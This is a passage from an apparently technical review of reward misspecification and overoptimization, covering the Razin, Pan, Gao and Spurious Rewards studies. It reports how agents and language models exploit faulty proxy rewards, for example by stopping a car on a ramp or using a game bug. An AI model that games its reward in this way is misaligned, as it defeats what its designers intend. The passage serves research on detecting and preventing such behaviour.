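For example, let γ_eval be 0.99 and R_max be 1, and suppose that the square root is 0.1. The bound is then 98.8 for γ = 0.5 and 110 for γ = 0.9, which favors the shortsighted agent. With a hundred times as much data, the square root is 0.01 and the bounds are about 98.1 and 92, which favors the farsighted one. (This ignores the effect of γ on Π_γ. The bound is also very loose, since no loss here can exceed 100.)

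Experiments confirmed the pattern. In 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, Jiang and colleagues gave the agent between 5 and 50 short records of experience. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, well below the evaluation discount of 0.99. Computing power had a similar effect in a larger problem, where the agent had an accurate simulator but too little time to search it fully. The best planning depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories per decision rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

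The agent in these experiments observes the same reward that the designer uses for scoring, so the reward is not misspecified. But a designer who had only a few records of experience and planned with γ = 0.99 could see poor behavior and blame the reward.

For a reward that a computer has inferred from someone's behavior, a change of discount factor can be more serious. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a proof that such a reward may not transfer to a different discount factor, even a very similar one. That 2024 paper considers methods that cannot tell a reward from a potential-shaped version of it. The learned reward may therefore contain an extra γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) on every step. At γ₁ the additions cancel, as in the earlier example of shaping. At γ₂ they leave

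−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂)[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The potential can be arbitrarily large, so the part in brackets can outweigh the true reward however close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

### Learned rewards and fresh policies

McKinney and colleagues found that some finished learned rewards could not train a new policy from scratch. Their original agent, the sampler, trains while a reward model learns from comparisons between clips of the sampler's behavior. The relearner is the new agent, trained from scratch on the finished reward. They generated the comparisons from a known reward, so they could score both agents on it.

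In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues gave the relearners the same algorithm and settings as the sampler. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more training, the sampler scored higher on the true reward, but the relearners scored lower. A designer who watched only the sampler would have preferred the rewards that were worst at training a new agent.

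The researchers suggest that the data explain this result. A sampler with a large budget spends most of its time running well, so the reward model gets few examples of the transition from bad running to good. It may then give poor guidance to a policy that is just starting to learn. If so, the policy fails to train, but the learned reward could still rank good running correctly.

McKinney and colleagues found a different problem in a 20 × 20 grid with an inside half and an outside half, where the agent should stay inside. The sampler seldom went outside, so the reward model had little data on that half and sometimes gave parts of it very high scores. Here they computed the relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, with a small allowance for randomness. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse. In the bad cases, the computed policy headed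 for the areas with spuriously high scores, so the reward was misspecified and the sampler's behavior had hidden the error. When they averaged five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, although the samplers' performance hardly changed.

Relearning doesn't always fail. In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, extra sampler training did not noticeably harm the relearners. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes a learned reward for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, that still produced a good policy after wind was added. Metoyer also cites work by Zheng and others in which learned rewards carried over to other kinds of agents.

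### Averages over several learners

If rankings vary so much between learners, a designer might look for a reward that does well on average. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* offers some evidence that designers can find one without training any agents. In the study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards taken from Booth and colleagues' data. For some choices, they were given an alignment score, the Kendall correlation between an expert's ranking of sample behaviors and the ranking by the reward's returns. They picked the reward that trained better 93% of the time with the score and 65% of the time without it.

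"Trained better" here means better on average over three algorithms, six learning rates and three rates of random exploration. This is compatible with Booth and colleagues' results, because an average can be predictable even when results differ between individual learners. But the average is narrow, because all three algorithms were closely related to Q-learning.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found less support for comparing rewards without training. It measured how far rewards written by language models were from the reward functions supplied with two sets of simulated control tasks, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. The distance had almost no correlation with how well the trained policies performed (−0.08 on one set and 0.08 on the other). Most of the language models' rewards were much closer to the supplied ones than random rewards were, which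 left less variation to explain.

For many of these tasks, the researchers chose a modest learner, PPO with default settings, because a stronger learner solved several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. That would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure.

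## Does the same reward teach one language model and fail another?

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than Hungry Thirsty does. Researchers can train several publicly released models on the same reward with the same algorithm, so the learners differ only in their networks and in their starting weights, which come from earlier training on text.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices, and a policy-gradient algorithm then trains the language model on the reward model's scores, usually with a KL penalty. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied which properties of a reward model make this training work. One of the two properties they identify can be calculated only for a specific language model.

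### Accuracy and reward variance

Engineers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, the reward model is correct if

R(x, y) − R(x, y′) and U(x, y) − U(x, y′)

have the same sign, or are both zero. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are.

Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that a policy π is likely to produce:

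Var = E_{y ~ π}[(R(x, y) − E_{y′ ~ π}[R(x, y′)])²]

The variance of the reward under π equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from π. Suppose a language model gives a good response half the time and a bad one otherwise. If a reward model scores them 1 and 0, the variance is 0.25. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is 0.0001, though both reward models are perfectly accurate. For a language model that gives the good response only once in a thousand tries, the variance under the first reward model falls to about 0.001.

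### Why low variance slows training

Policy-gradient algorithms make a response more likely when it scores better than the model's other responses. If all the likely responses score about the same, the algorithm has almost nothing to work with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average U on a prompt by a given amount is at least

K · (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

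Time here means the total size of many very small updates. K depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If K stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

Earlier work showed that low variance makes the gradient small. That left open whether the gradient could grow quickly once training begins, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small. In theory, K could change enough during training to make up for low variance, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments. The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training.

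Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training take arbitrarily long, while some reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly makes it fast. The accurate one puts all responses in the right order but keeps their scores within a range narrower than 1/T, where T can be arbitrarily large, so the variance of the scores is at most 1/T². The inaccurate one gives a score of 1 to a single good response and much lower scores to the rest, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. Training time with it is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the good response's starting probability.

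Multiplying all the scores by T would fix the accurate reward model without changing the task, but only in the simplest version of the proof. Razin and colleagues point out that the reward model could give a high score to a response that the language model almost never produces and nearly equal scores to the likely ones, so that the scores already use much of the allowed range. In practice, multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise from sampling only a few responses, and in preliminary experiments it did not change the pattern of results.

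The second theorem applies to policy gradients but not to best-of-N sampling. With best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the best of the N responses gets the highest score, however small the gap. Whether accuracy is enough therefore depends on the algorithm.

### Two rewards that change places

The third theorem is the closest to the cleaning robot's reversal. It describes two reward models and two groups of starting policies with the same average U. Each reward model trains one group quickly and can take arbitrarily long with the other.

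In a small case of the construction, a language model answers a math problem with a correct solution in words, a correct solution in code, or a wrong solution. U is 1 for either correct solution and 0 for the wrong one. The "words reward" gives 1 to the correct solution in words and −1 to the other two responses. The "code reward" gives 1 to the correct solution in code and −1 to the other two. Before training, model A gives the words solution 20% of the time and the code solution 0.01% of the time. Model B starts with these two percentages swapped.

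A reward that is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise has variance 4p(1 − p). The table also gives the training time until half the answers are correct, calculated from the policy-gradient equations with a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty.

| Starting model | Measure | Words reward | Code reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reward variance | 0.64 | 0.0004 |
| A | Training time | 1.6 | about 3,100 |
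| B | Reward variance | 0.0004 | 0.64 |
| B | Training time | about 3,100 | 1.6 |

Comparing these rewards with U gives no reason to prefer either, because both pass the best-policy test and both have an accuracy of one third over the three possible pairs. To choose between them, a designer has to know which solution the language model already tends to produce.

This example exaggerates what would happen to a real language model. The second and third theorems assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response, so it learns nothing about one response from another. Training a real network to solve problems in words might also improve its solutions in code. All three theorems assume exact gradients, whereas real algorithms estimate them from samples.

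### A proxy that beats the true reward for a while

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Because human judgments are expensive, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained five reward models to imitate ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training prompts that came with responses from Pythia rather than from a public dataset.

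They also built a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The table includes three of the five imitations.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
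| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers rescaled every reward to have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and responses, so the variance in the table is roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For the true reward, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, which doesn't help Pythia choose between responses.

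The perfectly accurate reward with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate rewards did. This does not show that a correctly specified reward can fail, because "perfectly accurate" means only that the reward ranks responses to the same prompt correctly. It gives half of the prompts a thousandth of their proper weight. A policy can therefore score higher by doing slightly better on the other half and far worse on the underweighted prompts, so the reward fails the policy-ranking test.

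The true reward is a better case because R and U are identical here. In the first couple of epochs (one epoch covers half of the prompts), Pythia improved more on the true reward when trained on an imitation than when trained on the true reward directly. With longer training on an imitation, the true reward leveled off sooner and could decline as the model began to exploit the imitation's errors. A designer would therefore choose the imitation for a short training budget and the true reward for a long one. This resembles Sorg's fishing agent, except that here the verdict depends only on the policy at the end of the budget.

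After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on the dataset's responses correlated at −0.51 with the gain in the true reward. These figures appear to come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation partly reflects that design. In a repeat with the smaller Pythia-1B, variance correlated at only 0.41 with the gain in the true reward, and at 0.26 when the researchers prepared that model on the same data as the reward models. The average of variance and accuracy correlated better with that gain than variance alone in both Pythia-1B experiments, at 0.89 and 0.29. Variance matters for speed, but it is not a reliable score for choosing a reward model.

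### Four public reward models

The third theorem predicts that the best reward model depends on the language model. To test this, Razin and colleagues used each of four public reward models to train six language models for two epochs. The table shows the average gain in the true reward over three runs, again measured by ArmoRM. "Instruct" marks models whose developer had already trained them to follow instructions.

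| Language model | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

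In the clearest reversal, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for the ordinary version of Llama-3.2-1B and the worst for the Instruct version. Both versions have the same architecture and size, so the difference comes from their starting weights. The gaps are several times larger than the variation between runs, though three runs is a small sample.

The other results support the theorem less well. For Pythia-1B, the top two reward models were too close to rank. At about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average for all three language models, although its lead on the Instruct version was within the noise. It also had the highest score of the four on RewardBench, a standard test of reward-model accuracy. A designer who ignored the language model and picked the top scorer would have done well in four of six cases.

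The results also depended on the algorithm. Those in the table come from RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the model's other responses to the same prompt. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had a clear lead on the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B with RLOO, but with GRPO, a similar method, the four reward models performed about equally.

RM-Gemma-2B shows that high variance is not enough. It had the highest variance for every language model and always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was also the least accurate and never produced the largest gain in the true reward.

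### Benchmarks for reward models

A benchmark such as RewardBench gives each reward model a single score, regardless of which language model it will train. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. This could mean a benchmark needs to account for the language model, or just that RewardBench was a poor test of the best reward models.

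Results from RewardBench's successor suggest that better prompts improve a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing prompts from other evaluations. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the paper reports that its scores correlate highly with performance in later use.

This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' results, because a single ranking can predict well on average and still be wrong for a particular language model, as with Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version. They also note that a benchmark may contain responses very different from those the language model will produce. Of the five imitations in the Pythia-2.8B experiment, the reward model trained only on the dataset was the most accurate on the dataset's responses and the least accurate on Pythia's own.

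### Random rewards that improve test scores

For mathematics, engineers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, and replaced the correct check with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

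| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models outside the Qwen2.5-Math line. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards, including rewards for wrong answers, but not reliably with coin flips. Llama and OLMo models usually stayed about the same or got worse with the spurious rewards, and the two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

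A coin-flip reward gives every policy the same expected reward, so by the learner-free definitions it cannot specify mathematics or any other task. But anyone who judged it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have called it a good reward. This is a more serious problem for the behavioral test than a misspecified reward that happens to work, because here R is unrelated to U.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before the experiment. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% instead, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training on coin-flip rewards, the model wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers.

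Other models do worse when they write code in their answers. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was correct 21% of the time with code and 40% without. When Shao and colleagues made models begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

They also combined some rewards with a ban on Python. With the ban, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer gained from the format reward. OLMo2-7B-SFT gained 8.9 points from the format reward and 5.5 from the wrong-answer reward, though both had made it worse without the ban. Code does not fully explain the results, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved when they combined the ban with the wrong-answer reward.

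### How a coin flip can train a model

It is surprising that rewards assigned by coin flip change a model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues used GRPO, which draws a group of responses to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. When the rewards are random, good and bad responses are equally likely to score above the average, so on average the updates make no response more or less likely. In Razin and colleagues' terms, every response has the same expected reward, so with exact gradients the model would learn nothing.

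However, GRPO also limits how much the model can gain from changing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) in one round. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a factor of 1 + ε, rewards above the average stop pushing it up, but rewards below the average can still push it down. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never holds it back. A lower limit, past which only upward pushes count, can protect both tokens. Common tokens therefore tend to gain probability, so the model does more of what it already did.

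Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the limits in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the steady gain over 650 steps, and performance rose or fell by chance across random seeds. So both the algorithm and the starting model affected whether coin-flip rewards appeared to work.

### Disputes over the gains

Some of the reported improvement may be measurement error. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on training language models by reinforcement learning, including "Spurious Rewards", and found that most reported scores for the untrained models well below those from official releases or standardized evaluations. Graphcore Research's summary of "Spurious Rewards" gives the disputed baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from coin flips falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2.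 The model trained on the format reward ends up about one point below that baseline.

Chandak and colleagues suggest that training may mostly have taught the models to cope with the test's format, and that better prompts or settings could have achieved the same without training. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, gives this some support. It reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training on coin flips. They say their results hold across several prompts.

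Another explanation, given in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is data contamination, which means that the model's training text included benchmark problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, summarizes the evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

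Results from AIME, a mathematics competition, show the same pattern. On the 2024 problems, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. The 2025 problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study. On these, random rewards, rewards for wrong answers and other substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage.

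*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch Qwen models from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. A question the model had learned to solve would also meet this condition, so the evidence is partly circular.

Studies also disagree about the effect of GRPO's limits. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one study found that the limits introduce too little bias to carry a learning signal. That study also reported gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the models' strength. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that with random rewards the limits mainly change how varied a model's responses are. It also reports that its training problems are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, though a benchmark could still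 be contaminated. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

Shao and colleagues have become more cautious in interpreting their results. In 2025, they suggested that training brought out useful reasoning that the model had already learned. In February 2026, they revised the abstract to warn that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements." The summary of the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training on spurious rewards as a control, to measure how much of a gain comes from the real reward.

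These replies weaken the claim that coin flips taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B mathematics, but the result still depends on the learner, consistent with the learner-relative view. If the model had memorized the test or had trouble with its format, that would also be a fact about the learner. It would also make the test score a poor measure of U, since the designer wanted better mathematics, not better recall.

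*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) best isolates the effect of the learner. It compares two versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. A model usually trains on its own responses, so two models see different data even if the reward rule is the same. In this experiment, both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Both also started with identical LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters that the training adjusts. The outcomes still differed. Luck in which responses earned a reward cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both versions.

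Language models also differ in whether they exploit a faulty reward. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model cannot exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the behavior that triggers it. But size is not the only factor, because Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

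## Do stronger optimizers exploit rewards that weaker ones do not?

Qwen and Llama models differ in more than strength, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of strength. A better test keeps the reward fixed and makes one kind of learner stronger in steps. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which is close to the idea of reachable policies.

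### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks: driving a few of the cars on a busy road, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks, chose a U to compare with each, and trained networks of different sizes on every reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

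| Task | Fault in R | Did U fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
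| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes, but not abruptly |

The true reward, U, fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, the proxy reward, R, jumped and U dropped once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition because the agent's behavior also changes qualitatively.

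The clearest case is a highway merge, where the designer wants short commutes and R is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the car they control join the highway, which slows the other traffic slightly. Large networks stop the car on the ramp, which can earn a higher reward. Suppose 19 cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, and everyone travels at 18 if a twentieth car merges. The average speed is 18 if that car merges and (19 × 20 + 0)/20 = 19 if it stays on the ramp, but then its passengers never get to work. Laidlaw and colleagues' automated cars exploited average speed in the same way.

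A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of this. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the change without measuring U, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. In the highway case, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. Each detector failed on at least one of five problems, where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

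In Riverraid, U did not fall as networks got larger, even though R looks badly wrong. U was the game score, which goes up when the plane destroys enemies, but R rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalized it for shooting. Larger networks shot less often, but they also flew better, survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. R was still exploitable, because some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game keeps running.

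The insulin result depends heavily on the choice of U. Larger networks protected the patient better from dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues scored them on expected cost. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency room visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A designer who cared more about health than cost would have preferred the larger networks.

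Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards to be faulty, so five out of nine also doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. But the experiments show that a reward can pass the behavioral test with one network and fail it with a larger one when nothing else about the task has changed.

### Training steps, actions and observations

Pan and colleagues varied strength in three other ways. One was the number of training steps, which they tested with the Riverraid reward that gives smooth movement too little weight. R and U rose together at first, but with further training R kept rising and U fell. This reward had caused no trouble as networks grew, so a designer who checked it only with larger networks would have missed the problem.

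To vary action resolution, they rounded the automated cars' acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then reduced the step. With finer control, R stayed about the same and U fell. To vary observation quality, they increased the rate of random COVID testing, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of the outbreak. U fell slightly and R showed no clear trend.

These two results are weaker evidence of exploitation, because U fell without a gain in R. That can happen when many policies earn about the same R and the learner ends up with one that is worse for the designer.

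Changing an agent's actions or observations also changes its task. In a Markov decision process, the available actions are part of the environment. An agent that can only brake hard or accelerate hard cannot make a car creep forward, however well it learns. If U falls when an agent is given finer actions, the change in task might be the reason. Changing the network size or the number of training steps leaves the task the same, although Pan and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks are not always more capable.

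### A reward model that stands in for people

Researchers can increase optimization more gradually with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, as Razin and colleagues later did. The score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model serves as U.

Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. R is the score from one of these smaller models. They then optimized a language model against R, by either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both R and the gold model's score throughout.

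To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old probability. It is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the new policy always gives a response that used to have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats.

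For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score below a given response. A single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws has a probability density of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For large n this is about log n − 1, so ten times as many samples add about 2.3 nats. The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound when some do.

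### How much optimization it takes to find a rare fault

Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to one bad response, which the language model produces with probability 0.0001. Best-of-n picks that response whenever it is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Samples n | Chance of picking the bad response | KL in nats | Highest possible chance at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|
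| 16 | 0.16% | 1.84 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.91 | 71% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 9.31 | 100% |

A designer who tests the reward model with 16 samples per prompt will see the bad response about once in 600 prompts and may well conclude that the reward model is fine. With 30,000 samples per prompt, the same reward model and language model usually produce the bad response.

The last column shows the limits of KL divergence as a measure of strength. It measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction, and some directions are much more dangerous than others. Most of best-of-n's divergence comes from preferring higher-scoring responses in general. A policy that raised only the bad response's probability, and kept the others in their original proportions, could give the bad response 26% of the time at the same divergence of 1.84 nats.

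Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in U, and also more before U began to fall. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare algorithms. The two methods look more alike when U is plotted against R, although U reached a higher peak with reinforcement learning.

### The rise and fall of U

Within each method, the results followed simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and U measured from its starting level, Gao and colleagues fitted

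best-of-n: U = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: U = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain in U, β sets the strength of its later decline, and both depend on the reward model. The formula for best-of-n was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Setting the slope to zero gives the amount of optimization at which U is highest. For best-of-n, this is d = α/2β, where U is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, it is d = e^(α/β − 1), where U is βd. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Halving β to 0.1 would move the peak to 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples, more than anyone would draw. A modestly better reward model can therefore look safe in practice even if it is still misspecified.

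Larger reward models did better in a predictable way. As reward model size increased, α and β both changed smoothly for best-of-n, while for reinforcement learning α stayed nearly constant and β fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in U mainly to responses unlike those the reward model trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in R cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose R is U plus independent noise, and U and the noise are both normally distributed around 0 with the same variance. Among responses with a given R, the average U is then R/2, so selecting for higher R still raises U on average, but half as fast as R.

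According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), methods such as best-of-n can make U improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall at first and then recover, instead of rising and then falling. If U falls and then recovers, the reward function looks worse under a weak optimizer than under a strong one.

### Policy size in the same experiment

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters as policies, using the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher U and gained less from optimization, but U peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between R and U was nearly the same. Repeating the comparison with a much larger reward model gave similar results.

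This counts against the simple claim that bigger learners exploit more. If larger policies were better at finding faults in R, we would expect U to peak earlier for the larger model, or the gap between R and U to grow wider. The 6-billion-parameter model even stayed closer to its starting policy over the same number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also caution that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward. The experiment also cannot detect a policy that exploits faults in the gold model, because U is defined as the gold model's score.

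The result is compatible with Pan and colleagues' because size plays a different role in the two experiments. Pan and colleagues' agents learned the task from R, so a small network might never learn the harmful behavior. Both of Gao and colleagues' language models could already write fluent text and follow instructions before they were optimized against R. Comparing them at the same KL divergence also removes any difference in how quickly optimization changes them.

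### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train a language model directly on people's choices between responses. They still have a reward, but it is implicit in the policy. Apart from a constant for each prompt x, it is

R(x, y) = b · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where b sets how strongly the method discourages movement away from π₀. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods at seven values of b. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4's comparisons with human-written summaries as U.

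U again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models were often best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support the general shape more than the exact formula.

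The smallest model started to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest was the least prone to it. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. In these methods the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues had already found to be beneficial. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger reward model.

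KL divergence may not be comparable even between sizes of the same model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines training that encourages varied responses instead of closeness to the starting policy. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimized severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not immediately collapse, so overoptimization did not consistently increase or decrease with model size.

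Gold models remain common in this research. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses one built from Llama-3.1-8B, which matched the recorded preferences in 75.2% of validation comparisons. That is good for a reward model, but many responses could still get high scores from the gold model without pleasing people.

### Best-of-n with newer models

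In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment on a larger scale. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt.

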